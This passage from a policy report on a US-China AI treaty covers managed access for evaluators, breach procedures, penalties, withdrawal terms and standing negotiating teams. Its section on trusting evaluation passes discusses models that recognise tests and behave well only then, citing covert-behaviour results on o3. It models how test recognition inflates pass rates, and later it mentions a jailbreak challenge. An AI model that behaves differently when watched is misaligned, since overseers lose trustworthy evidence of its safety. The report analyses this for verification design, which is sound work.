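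The Chemical Weapons Convention handles a similar problem through "managed access". Any party can demand a challenge inspection of any site on another party's territory. The host must let the inspectors in, but it may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present. It can also have inspectors choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance another way.

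A treaty on AI could apply the same bargain. A developer that won't show its source code could let evaluators test saved copies of the model that they pick at random, or it could run the evaluators' queries on the code and return the results. But the precedent is largely untested in the hardest cases, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century. The host can also wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive before admitting them. Chemical residues may last much longer than that, but a developer can delete a file in seconds. The access clause would therefore need to require developers to preserve records at all times and treat deletion itself as a violation.

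National testing with jointly written tests is probably the most that Washington or Beijing would accept at first. The two governments could reserve secure rooms for disputed results, which would keep foreign visits rare and give each side's testers a reason to report honestly.

### How far to trust a pass

Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's own view that evaluations can't certify a model as safe. Small changes in a prompt can alter a score, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. Results also depend on the tools and software around the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many early evaluations treated models like chatbots, which is a poor guide to what the same models can do when given a computer and hours to work. A pass mark therefore means little unless the treaty also fixes the tools, the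 amount of computing allowed per question and how hard testers must try to draw out the model's abilities. Even then the score may be unstable. When METR tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how METR treated some of the runs.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research says its joint work with OpenAI has demonstrated this, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In a 2025 experiment by Apollo and OpenAI, training against covert behaviour cut its rate in tests of OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. Under a treaty that set the pass mark at 1%, the model would have failed before this training and passed afterwards. Part of the fall may have come from the model recognising more of the tests. To explain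 all of it, the model would have had to recognise about 97% of them and behave well each time, which seems unlikely, but the experiment can't show how much of the improvement was real.

A simple model shows what recognition does to a pass mark. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *q* of real situations, recognises a fraction *r* of tests, and always behaves well in those. In *n* independent tests:

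chance of a perfect score = [1 − (1 − *r*) × *q*]ⁿ

Take a model that misbehaves 5% of the time and a treaty that demands a perfect score on 300 tests.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance that it passes |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | Less than one in a million |
| 80% | 5% |
| 95% | 47% |
| 99% | 86% |

If the model recognises none of the tests, 300 tests without misbehaviour justify 95% confidence that it misbehaves less than 1% of the time. If it recognises 80% of them, the same result justifies 95% confidence only that the rate is below 5%. Running more tests helps as long as some go unrecognised, but evaluators don't know what share the model recognises. They can try to estimate it from the model's reasoning and activations, which is a strong reason to ask for access to more than outputs. They can also hide tests in ordinary work, or study records of what the model did outside tests.

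Scientists can calculate how doubt shrinks as testing increases, but not how much doubt a government should accept. In the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, as War on the Rocks recounts, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, because seismographs couldn't always tell a nuclear test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgements. The talks on a full ban failed, and the 1963 treaty didn't cover underground tests.

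An evaluation clause should give failures more weight than passes. If evaluators confirm a dangerous ability, the run should stop, because that finding is good evidence whatever else the tests missed. A pass should allow training to continue only to the next test point, and it should expire, perhaps after six months, because better tools can draw new abilities out of a model whose weights haven't changed.

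## Staging the commitments, answering violations and ending the agreement

The United States and China would give up different things under a cap on training compute, a duty to notify, a chip register and access for evaluators. If each provision took effect as soon as its text was ready, one government could get what it wanted and then lose interest in the rest. Negotiators can guard against this by making the provisions depend on one another. For example, the cap could start on the day both countries open their chip registers, and lapse if inspectors lose access.

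### Which commitments come first

The most cautious approach starts with modest steps. Scher and colleagues describe one version but do not recommend it. The United States and China would first promise not to be the first to launch AI cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or election systems, and would begin tracking chips. They would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most powerful systems, and give notice of large training runs. Next, they would test inspections while negotiating a cap. The incident channel from September 2026 belongs near the start of this path.

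Small steps let each government see how the other behaves before it risks more. But they take time, and leaders can stop at any point and call the result a success. Meanwhile, both countries accumulate chips, so cheating would take less time. Scher and colleagues add that once someone has trained a model that is dangerous just to run, states would have to control inference too, which requires more intrusive monitoring.

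A conditional treaty settles the terms of a pause now but delays the pause until agreed evidence appears. Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, for example, training stops only if auditors find the risk unacceptable. A government that doubts the danger loses little by signing, because it expects the pause never to start. But the evidence would probably come from the leading developer's newest model, so the government with the most to lose from a pause would also control most of the evidence. The inspectors and the chip register would also have to be in place by the time that evidence appeared, or the first year of the pause would be spent counting chips.

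Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, before negotiating, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Six months is a short time to negotiate a treaty, given that the two governments took about eighteen weeks to hold the first session of a dialogue they had already agreed to.

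AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports how Amodei ranks possible agreements with China and other adversaries. He considers a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. He thinks it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder again to agree on a "speed limit" for models that improve their own successors. He ranks a pause, or any other substantial limit on the overall rate of development, as the least feasible. He argues that a speed limit would reduce strategic advantage only a little, and compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent.

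By Amodei's ranking, a compute cap near today's largest runs is probably about as hard to agree on as the speed limit, while MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is close to a pause. But the ranking is by political difficulty, and the easiest agreement to sign may be among the hardest to verify, because inspectors can count chips but can't see what a secret laboratory uses a model for.

Negotiators could combine the three approaches by starting with whatever takes longest to build. The register of new chips should come first, because every month of delay adds chips that inspectors will later have to find. While officials set it up, both countries could agree, for six months at a time, not to exceed the largest training run so far. Under this freeze, nobody would have to give up an existing model. The treaty could also specify what evidence would turn the freeze into a full pause, so the two governments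 don't have to negotiate the terms during an emergency.

### Trading chips for inspections

The most obvious exchange is for Washington to relax its export controls in return for the right to inspect Chinese data centres. Many people who want to slow AI down would oppose it. Quartz quotes Amodei as writing that the United States "should absolutely not be selling chips" to the Chinese Communist Party. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also backs restrictions on chipmaking equipment, because he doesn't want China to overtake the United States and its allies during a slowdown.

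Chinese state media treat such restrictions as a reason to distrust the whole idea. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes a Global Times comment that Amodei's plan would curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci accepts that the controls may be sound but argues that emphasising them leaves less political room for a partnership.

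A more practical objection is that China could stop inspections at any time, while the United States couldn't take back chips it had delivered. Suppose Washington releases 100,000 H100-class chips after each successful quarter of inspections, and Beijing expels the inspectors after the third delivery. China keeps 300,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about 96 days at 40% of their peak throughput.

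Washington could instead lease Chinese companies computing power in inspected data centres in a third country, and switch it off if inspections stopped. It could also sell chips that run only approved models, once such chips are widely available. Beijing may not value either offer much, since both would leave it dependent on American goodwill. Both offers will also lose value as China's own chips improve, so Washington has a reason to make them early.

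A treaty would also change the purpose of export controls. In MIRI's draft, the controls mainly target states outside the agreement, while members may keep using AI chips as long as inspectors can supervise the chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly gives states without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology if they accept inspections. China might find export controls easier to accept if it helped run them and was no longer their main target.

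### From a query to a penalty

Suppose country B's satellites find large cooling towers beside an unregistered building in country A. The building could hold 50,000 H100-class chips. MIRI's draft provides the following steps.

| Step | What happens | Time limit in MIRI's draft | How A could obstruct it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query | B explains its concern to A | A acknowledges within 36 hours and answers within 5 days | Give a plausible false answer |
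| Consultation | Technical experts meet in closed session and compare records | None | Play for time |
| Special inspection | Inspectors approved by both countries enter the site | Access within 24 hours of approval | Veto the inspection |
| Finding | The Executive Council decides whether A broke the agreement | None | Veto the finding |
| Penalty | More monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions or force | None | Veto the penalty, refuse to comply or leave |

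The vetoes are a serious flaw in the draft. Its Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and both must approve an inspection, so either could block a search of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting a challenge inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its own Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours.

A two-member council can't use that voting rule, but it can borrow from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The UN Security Council lifted its sanctions under that deal, and the negotiators wanted to prevent Russia or China from vetoing their return. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would therefore return automatically unless the Security Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help restore them. An AI agreement could similarly let B suspend its matching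 obligations unless both governments certified within ten days that they had resolved the matter.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the Iran deal's sanctions mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. By then Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, far above the deal's limit of 3.67%. The mechanism prevented a veto from legally blocking the sanctions, but it couldn't make other states enforce them or erase what Iran had learned.

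The Iranian procedure would also be too slow for a training run. It allowed up to 35 days for consultations and then 30 days at the Security Council, or 65 days in all. The 10²⁶ FLOP run in the specimen notice takes 58 days on 50,000 H100s. A faster procedure might allow five days for the answer, five for consultation, one to open the site, seven for the inspectors' report and three for a finding. In those 21 days the chips would perform another 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the run was 30 days old when B asked about it, the total would be 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still under a 10²⁶ cap.

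It would therefore be safer for A to switch off the suspected cluster during the inquiry. If A turned out to be innocent, B could pay for the lost time, which would come to about $50 million for 21 days at a rent of $2 an hour per chip. That sum would be small compared with the harm from an undetected breach, but large enough to discourage B from complaining just to disrupt A's companies.

Inspectors may also find ambiguous evidence. In the 1980s the United States said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the two countries' 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests. Many seismologists disagreed, because explosions of the same size produced stronger signals at the main Soviet test site than in Nevada. In 1988 the two countries allowed each other to measure a test on site. A compute agreement should likewise let a joint technical panel publish its estimate of a training run's size, with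 the margin of error, before either government decides whether to accuse the other of cheating.

The penalties in MIRI's draft treaty go as far as sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The draft calls these measures Protective Actions and describes them as a last resort, and members promise not to treat them as provocations. The threat might be credible against a small state, but the United States and China both know that a strike by one on the other could start a war between nuclear powers, whatever the treaty said.

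The smaller penalties are more credible. Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must both approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, so a government could respond to a breach by refusing to approve the other country's next runs. It could also stop chip deliveries or resume its own training. The treaty should specify the response to each kind of breach, so that a late notice doesn't lead to the same crisis as a hidden data centre.

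### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty deters cheating only if it outweighs the chance of getting away with it. Let *d* again be the probability that inspectors detect a violation in time to cancel its benefits, *G* the gain from undetected cheating and *P* the penalty. If honest behaviour scores zero, then:

expected result of cheating = (1 − *d*) × *G* − *d* × *P*

Suppose, for illustration, that *d* is 0.6 and *G* is 10. The expected result is then 4 − 0.6*P*, which falls below zero once the penalty exceeds about 6.7. If *d* rises to 0.9, a penalty of just over 1.1 is enough, so better detection can replace harsher punishment.

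Real penalties are less certain than this. If only half of detected violations are punished, the penalty has to exceed 13.3. False accusations also raise the threshold, because they make honesty less attractive. If an honest government has a 10% chance of suffering the same penalty by mistake, the threshold rises from 6.7 to 8.

The most important omission is that some gains cannot be reversed. The owner of a smuggled missile can destroy it once inspectors find it, but the owner of a trained model can keep hidden copies of the file despite sanctions. If a cheat keeps the full gain after being caught, the penalty must exceed *G* ÷ *d* to deter cheating.

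| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if detection cancels the gain | Penalty needed if the cheat keeps the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | More than 23.3 | More than 33.3 |
| 60% | More than 6.7 | More than 16.7 |
| 90% | More than 1.1 | More than 11.1 |
| 100% | Any penalty | More than 10 |

Even certain detection will not deter a government that expects to finish the forbidden model and values it more than it fears the penalty. A leader who believes that whoever wins the AI race wins everything may value the model far above any penalty. If the model gave its owner lasting military superiority or escaped human control, it might be impossible to impose the penalty. Deterrence therefore depends much more on catching a training run before it finishes than on threatening a heavier punishment afterwards.

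The model also treats a government as a single actor that weighs risks carefully. In practice, a ministry or company might cheat without the leader's knowledge, or officials might overestimate their chance of hiding it. And a government that loses little by leaving the agreement can withdraw instead of accepting a heavy penalty.

### Moving the thresholds

MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would endanger security. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it. The two governments can also amend the agreement itself if both agree. Other members may suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote. These rules would allow a quick response to a new training method, though middle powers may hesitate to join a treaty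 that two other states can rewrite.

The vetoes also favour whichever government wants looser limits. A fixed cap weakens as algorithms improve, so such a government can block every change and wait. If efficiency triples each year, the cap will allow the equivalent of 27 times as much compute by the first review conference. Other proposals would review thresholds more often. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil want a meeting in Geneva at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler suggest revisions as often as every couple of months.

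The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its parties tighten limits on chemicals already on its list without waiting for new ratifications. They agree on an "adjustment" to the schedule of cuts, which normally binds every party six months after official notice. If consensus fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The original protocol required developed countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying gases by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties adjusted this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

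A compute treaty could use adjustments to change numbers and amendments to cover new subjects, such as inference. The voting rule would be harder to copy, because neither the United States nor China is likely to let other states outvote it on its most valuable technology. The two could get a similar result by agreeing beforehand that the cap would fall by a set amount each year, down to the lowest level inspectors could still check, unless both governments voted to hold it steady. A government that wanted looser limits would then have to persuade the other.

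Raising a threshold should be slower than lowering it. If a low cap turns out to be unnecessary, the parties can raise it later, but they can't undo the training of a dangerous model.

### Leaving the agreement and relaxing its limits

Any lasting agreement needs rules for a member that wants to leave before the danger has passed. MIRI's draft has no end date. A state may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula common in arms control treaties, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must remove or disable its monitored chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it can still face Protective Actions if it tries to build superintelligence.

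Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties. A great power would probably stop complying rather than dismantle its chip industry for permission to leave. They mention stronger options, such as switches that let each country permanently shut off the other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several governments renew their licences. These would make leaving much harder, but either country might fear that the other would use the switches in an unrelated crisis.

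Finke suggests only four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. If a country outside the agreement got enough chips to match the leading members and started building, the members would need to be able to leave before it overtook them. Finke's four months protect a state that wants to leave, whereas MIRI's year protects the states that stay. Notice periods in past treaties vary just as widely. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six months, and the Washington Naval Treaty required two years.

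The cap should continue to apply throughout the notice period, however long it is. Otherwise a state could announce its withdrawal, train a forbidden model the same day and claim to have followed the procedure.

Governments also need to know when the limits have served their purpose and can end. None of the treaties Finke surveyed sets conditions for ending it once it has succeeded, so AI negotiators have little to copy. Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. In order of importance, a condition should be met only when AI development has become safe enough (accuracy), preserve each state's freedom to change its mind (sovereignty), leave little doubt about whether it has been met (verifiability), and have worked in earlier treaties (precedent). Finke's ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

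| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, so ending needs everyone's consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
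| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress in safety and preparedness is the only condition that Finke rates high on accuracy, but it is hard to write into a treaty. A council of experts could decide when progress was sufficient, but governments may disagree with the council about which risks matter or how much risk to accept. Technical tests can miss weaknesses. In one test that Finke describes, paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get a protected model to produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the private test would have relaxed its limits too soon.

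The absence of incidents is weak evidence that the limits can be lifted safely, because models trained under a cap may be safe when larger ones are not. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident deliberately. A single global project might end the race between companies, but it could become more powerful than some of the states that created it, and any country whose participation was required could block it.

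Finke therefore recommends a first phase of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions must cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The parties would then have to accept them. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the first phase by two years or let the agreement end. Finke would include the withdrawal clause only because an outside state might catch up.

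This plan lets governments sign before they know exactly what would make AI safe. But the agreement ends unless everyone accepts the new conditions or an extension, so the party that wants to race has an advantage when the hardest decision is made. Developers could spend the fifth year preparing for the expiry. MIRI's draft would instead continue until its members agreed to change it. Scher and colleagues suggest that they might do so once safety researchers had several years of success, a consensus that their methods worked, and strong controls against misuse. A compromise would keep the cap in force while the parties negotiated the conditions, with a guaranteed vote every two years so that neither could postpone the decision forever.

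### The case against signing

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, wants the United States to talk to China about AI but sign nothing enforceable. Its *AI Dialogue with China* argues that formal limits constrain the party that honours them and help the one that doesn't. It points to Japan, which left the Washington Naval Treaty after other navies had spent years planning around its limits, and to the Soviet Union, which joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built a huge weapons programme. The think tank expects the same trouble with AI, since it sees no equivalent of a warship's tonnage and thinks lawful research looks like forbidden research.

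The naval example is weaker than it seems, because Japan had to give two years' notice and its withdrawal ended the treaty for everyone. The old limits therefore didn't legally bind its rivals once Japan was free to build. The United States had also chosen not to build up to those limits for much of the treaty's life. The example still shows that a long agreement can leave a country unprepared when it ends, and companies that had reorganised around a compute cap would need time to adjust.

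The Soviet programme that violated the Biological Weapons Convention shows only what can happen when states trust a promise they can't verify, because the convention had no inspectors and no routine way to check compliance. The convention also didn't make the United States give up its weapons programme, because President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969.

Treaties with better verification have a better, though imperfect, record. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while inspectors from each side watched. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile,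 and left the treaty in 2019. In both cases the other side discovered the cheating but took years to respond.

Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme during the 1980s while international inspectors were visiting its declared nuclear sites. The inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. A compute treaty could fail in the same way if it allowed inspections only of registered data centres.

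The Iran nuclear deal complicates the idea that agreements favor cheaters, because it failed when the United States, which could verify Iran's compliance, decided it wanted different terms. International inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits when the United States left in 2018, and Iran kept to them for about another year.

These cases can't prove that inspections cause compliance, because governments that intend to cheat are less likely to admit inspectors. But the cases do suggest that the think tank's objection is strongest against promises nobody can check, such as MIRI's restrictions on algorithm research, which a few people could break with ordinary computers. The objection is weaker against a high cap on training runs, because chips and operations can be counted even though capability can't.

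The R Street Institute would accept voluntary norms, crisis channels and efforts to reach a consensus on military AI. A government loses almost nothing if the other side ignores a crisis channel. Voluntary norms, however, have the same weakness as an unverified treaty. An honest government may follow them while its rival does not, and without inspectors the honest one may never find out.

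## Building negotiating teams that stay in place

Direct engagement between the United States and China on AI safety stopped for two years after the Geneva meeting of May 2024, according to aisafetychina. Asia Society reports that neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post behind it survived the change of administration. The officials who restarted the dialogue in 2026 probably had little earlier work to build on.

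A standing negotiating team is a delegation with its own technical staff that a government keeps together between rounds of talks. Such teams are more necessary for talks on compute than for most negotiations, because definitions or inspection methods can go out of date between rounds.

### What the team does between rounds

After each round, the team's lawyers update the draft treaty and put any wording still in dispute in square brackets. Its engineers do the same for the technical annexes. When a new AI chip comes out, for example, they work out how many H100s it should count as and whether the planned inspections would work on it. If this work waits until the delegations meet, they will spend the round on it.

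The team also tests proposals at home. Before offering to give 30 days' notice of training runs, it can ask several developers to fill in a draft notification form for a past run and see which fields are hard to complete. It can also send mock inspectors into a domestic data centre. Many governments held trial inspections at their own chemical plants while negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention.

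Ministers can talk only occasionally between rounds. In July 2026, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, spoke by video for more than an hour with He Lifeng to prepare for Xi's visit, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026). Engineers who know their counterparts could settle a question about a definition in an afternoon. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, told Chow in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that continued talks also let Washington see where China is going with AI. Beijing can learn just as much about the United States, so each team needs written rules on what its engineers may discuss.

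Finally, a standing team can meet quickly after an incident. Triolo told VOA that the new incident channel would probably need dedicated technical staff. If an AI agent shut down a hospital in the other country, staff who already had a secure line and a common report form could compare logs within hours. But the staff can't force the other side to answer. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis phone line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call.

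### Who belongs on the team and what it may decide

A core of about 20 full-time staff might be enough, with more specialists on call in ministries and laboratories.

| Members | Work between rounds | What could go wrong without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead negotiator | Holds the ministries to one position | The other side hears several positions |
| Lawyers | Maintain the draft and list the domestic laws it requires | The government promises what it can't carry out |
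| Chip and training engineers | Update the counting rules | Developers evade a limit by renaming a stage of training |
| Evaluators | Try out test methods and estimate their errors | The treaty sets a meaningless pass mark |
| Intelligence officials | Judge which violations they could detect | The treaty contains limits nobody can check |
| Trade officials | Follow chip sales and export rules | A new export rule upsets the talks without warning |
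| Interpreters | Keep an agreed glossary in both languages | One word creates two different duties |

Interpreters matter because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Kimmel warns that when the two governments refer to safety or controllability, they may mean protecting users or protecting their own technology and national security. An interpreter who has worked on the draft for a year is more likely to notice this ambiguity.

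Each team member also needs a counterpart with similar expertise on the other side. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says that the Geneva meeting went badly because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society instead describes the American side as generalists without technical capacity. By either account, one side lacked engineers who could work through a problem with the other side's engineers. The teams could avoid this by exchanging lists of members before each round.

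Engineers and evaluators will be the hardest to hire. They earn more in industry, and a security clearance can take months. Their past employers may also make them politically unacceptable. Asia Society reports that in April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns because he had worked for Anthropic, four days after he became head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American testing institute. Nearly everyone who has trained a frontier model has worked for a developer, so a government that excludes them all will have few candidates. It would do better to require them to sell their shares and stay out of decisions about a former employer.

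The head of government should give the team a written mandate. The mandate could let the team settle wording, units and forms on its own, and agree on the number of inspections, subject to approval at home. Only the head of government should be able to offer a cap or a change in export controls.

Slow approval can undo much of the benefit of a permanent team. If five agencies each take two weeks to review an annex, the team waits ten weeks when they review it one after another, but only two when they review it at the same time. For technical text, the government could treat silence after two weeks as consent. An agency that objects would have a week to persuade a committee of deputy ministers, and the lead negotiator could take any remaining dispute to the head of government through a single senior aide.

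### What technical experts settled in earlier talks

Scientists have helped governments negotiate arms control since the 1950s. In 1958 Eisenhower, Khrushchev and British prime minister Harold Macmillan agreed to hold a conference on how to detect nuclear tests. Washington had not yet decided whether to stop testing, according to the National Security Archive. Experts from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had told the American scientists that their mission was purely technical, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Scoville recalls in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that the Soviet delegates tried to put an agreement to stop testing on the agenda, but the Western delegates refused.

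After seven weeks of technical work, the experts agreed unanimously that about 170 land stations and ten ships, backed by some inspections, could police a ban on tests down to about five kilotons. Their work made political talks possible, and the day after they agreed, Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend testing for a year once negotiations began.

But the experts had relied heavily on data from one underground explosion, known as Rainier. In October 1958, new American tests showed that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who had led the American experts, called the new data considerably more reliable. The Americans then had to reopen a report that Moscow considered settled, which damaged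 trust. The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, and the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next 30 years, even though by the late 1960s monitoring was as good as negotiators had wanted in 1963. A compute treaty would repeat the experts' mistake if it based its monitoring rules on a few experiments with one type of chip.

The Group of Scientific Experts, which the Geneva disarmament conference set up in 1976 on a Swedish proposal, had much longer to work. For most of its 20 years, governments were not negotiating a complete test ban. The group designed a worldwide exchange of seismic data and tried it out in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. When governments began negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in January 1994, they could adopt much of the group's design, and they finished in under three years.

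The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, despite the good seismology behind it. India blocked it in Geneva, so its supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and China has signed but not ratified it. The monitoring network operates anyway and has detected all six North Korean nuclear tests.

The Standing Consultative Commission handled problems after a treaty had entered into force. The United States and the Soviet Union created it in 1972 to oversee the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the first limits on offensive missiles. It met in private at least twice a year, and either side could call an extra session. In 1974 it produced procedures for dismantling surplus weapons. The Americans also used it to ask about what looked like forbidden new missile silos. The Soviets replied that these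 were launch control centres, and American intelligence later accepted this. The commission's members discussed the illegal Soviet radar for years without success, until a change of policy in Moscow led the Soviets to dismantle it.

In the Iran nuclear talks, two scientists had enough rank to make commitments themselves. Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary and a nuclear physicist, and Ali Akbar Salehi, a nuclear engineer who ran Iran's atomic energy agency, joined the talks in February 2015. Washington wanted Iran to stay at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Moniz and Salehi helped turn that aim into numbers, including a limit of 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, while American government laboratories checked the calculations. The two sides announced a framework on 2 April and the full deal on 14 July. But the one-year aim, the timing of sanctions relief and the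 length of the limits were political choices, and Washington left the deal in 2018 despite the technical agreement on centrifuges.

### What happens to a draft in 30 months

Suppose a measure of AI capability, such as the length of software task that a model can complete, doubles every four months. Over a negotiation of *T* months:

growth = 2^(*T* ÷ 4)

| Negotiation | Approximate length | Doublings | Growth in the measure |
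| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New START, 2009–10 | 11 months | 2.75 | 7 times |
| Iran deal, 2013–15, from the interim agreement | 20 months | 5 | 32 times |
| First US-Soviet missile limits, 1969–72 | 30 months | 7.5 | 181 times |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1994–96 | 32 months | 8 | 256 times |

Over a 30-month negotiation, the length of task that models can manage would grow from one hour to 181 hours, or about four and a half working weeks. If it doubled only once a year, it would grow less than sixfold. The faster trend may not last that long, and a model that can manage tasks 181 times longer isn't 181 times as dangerous. But even the slower rate would make most of the original tests useless.

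A compute cap would also become outdated during the talks. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, negotiators who tentatively set a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP at the start would need to lower it to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP after 30 months to allow the same capability.

Asia Society expects the current dialogue to take at least one to two years to produce technical channels and narrow confidence-building measures, and a treaty would take longer. The teams can save time by separating the fast-changing numbers from the slower-changing text and giving the numbers to a joint technical body.

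| Provision | What the teams can write in advance | What to leave to the technical body |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap on training compute | Who must obey it, and that it covers every stage of training | The figure within an agreed range, and how to count new number formats |
| Training notification | The deadlines, the fields and who may read them | How many H100s a new chip counts as |
| Chip register | The duty to declare chips and the right to check them | Which chips are powerful enough to count |
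| Evaluation access | Who appoints evaluators and what follows a failed test | The questions, tools and computing allowed in each test |
| Monitoring equipment | The right to install it and to take samples apart first | Approved devices and their calibration |
| Breach and withdrawal | Nearly everything | Estimates of the size of a suspicious run |

The agreed range keeps the main decision with the leaders. They could, for instance, let the technical body set the cap each year between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. If efficiency triples annually, the cap would reach the bottom of the range in about two years, and the leaders would have to decide again.

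Governments can also build part of the verification system before they agree on a treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends building an incomplete system with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once governments want an agreement. It also recommends developing secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. Each team could start this work at its own country's data centres.

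### Who holds the AI brief in Washington and Beijing

Bessent, who runs the dialogue for Washington, is also the lead American official on relations with China, according to Mint. Asia Society expects his small staff to struggle, because many other agencies will want to take part and the Treasury has traditionally had little to do with AI.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has led the White House's new Super Intelligence Force since October. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) describes him as a long-time Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, he and the task force's other leaders, including the chairman of the FTC and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, report to Trump and his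 chief of staff. They have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and what the federal government should do.

The task force's work is mostly domestic. Gold (2026) reports in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the task force is focusing on using current law to make companies behave responsibly. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* lists committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, but none on talks with China. The incident-reporting committee could still help the dialogue, because the incident channel depends on companies' domestic reports.

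Most of the government's technical knowledge is outside the Treasury. CAISI has the most experience testing frontier models, although in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations temporarily. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Bessent could borrow staff from both agencies.

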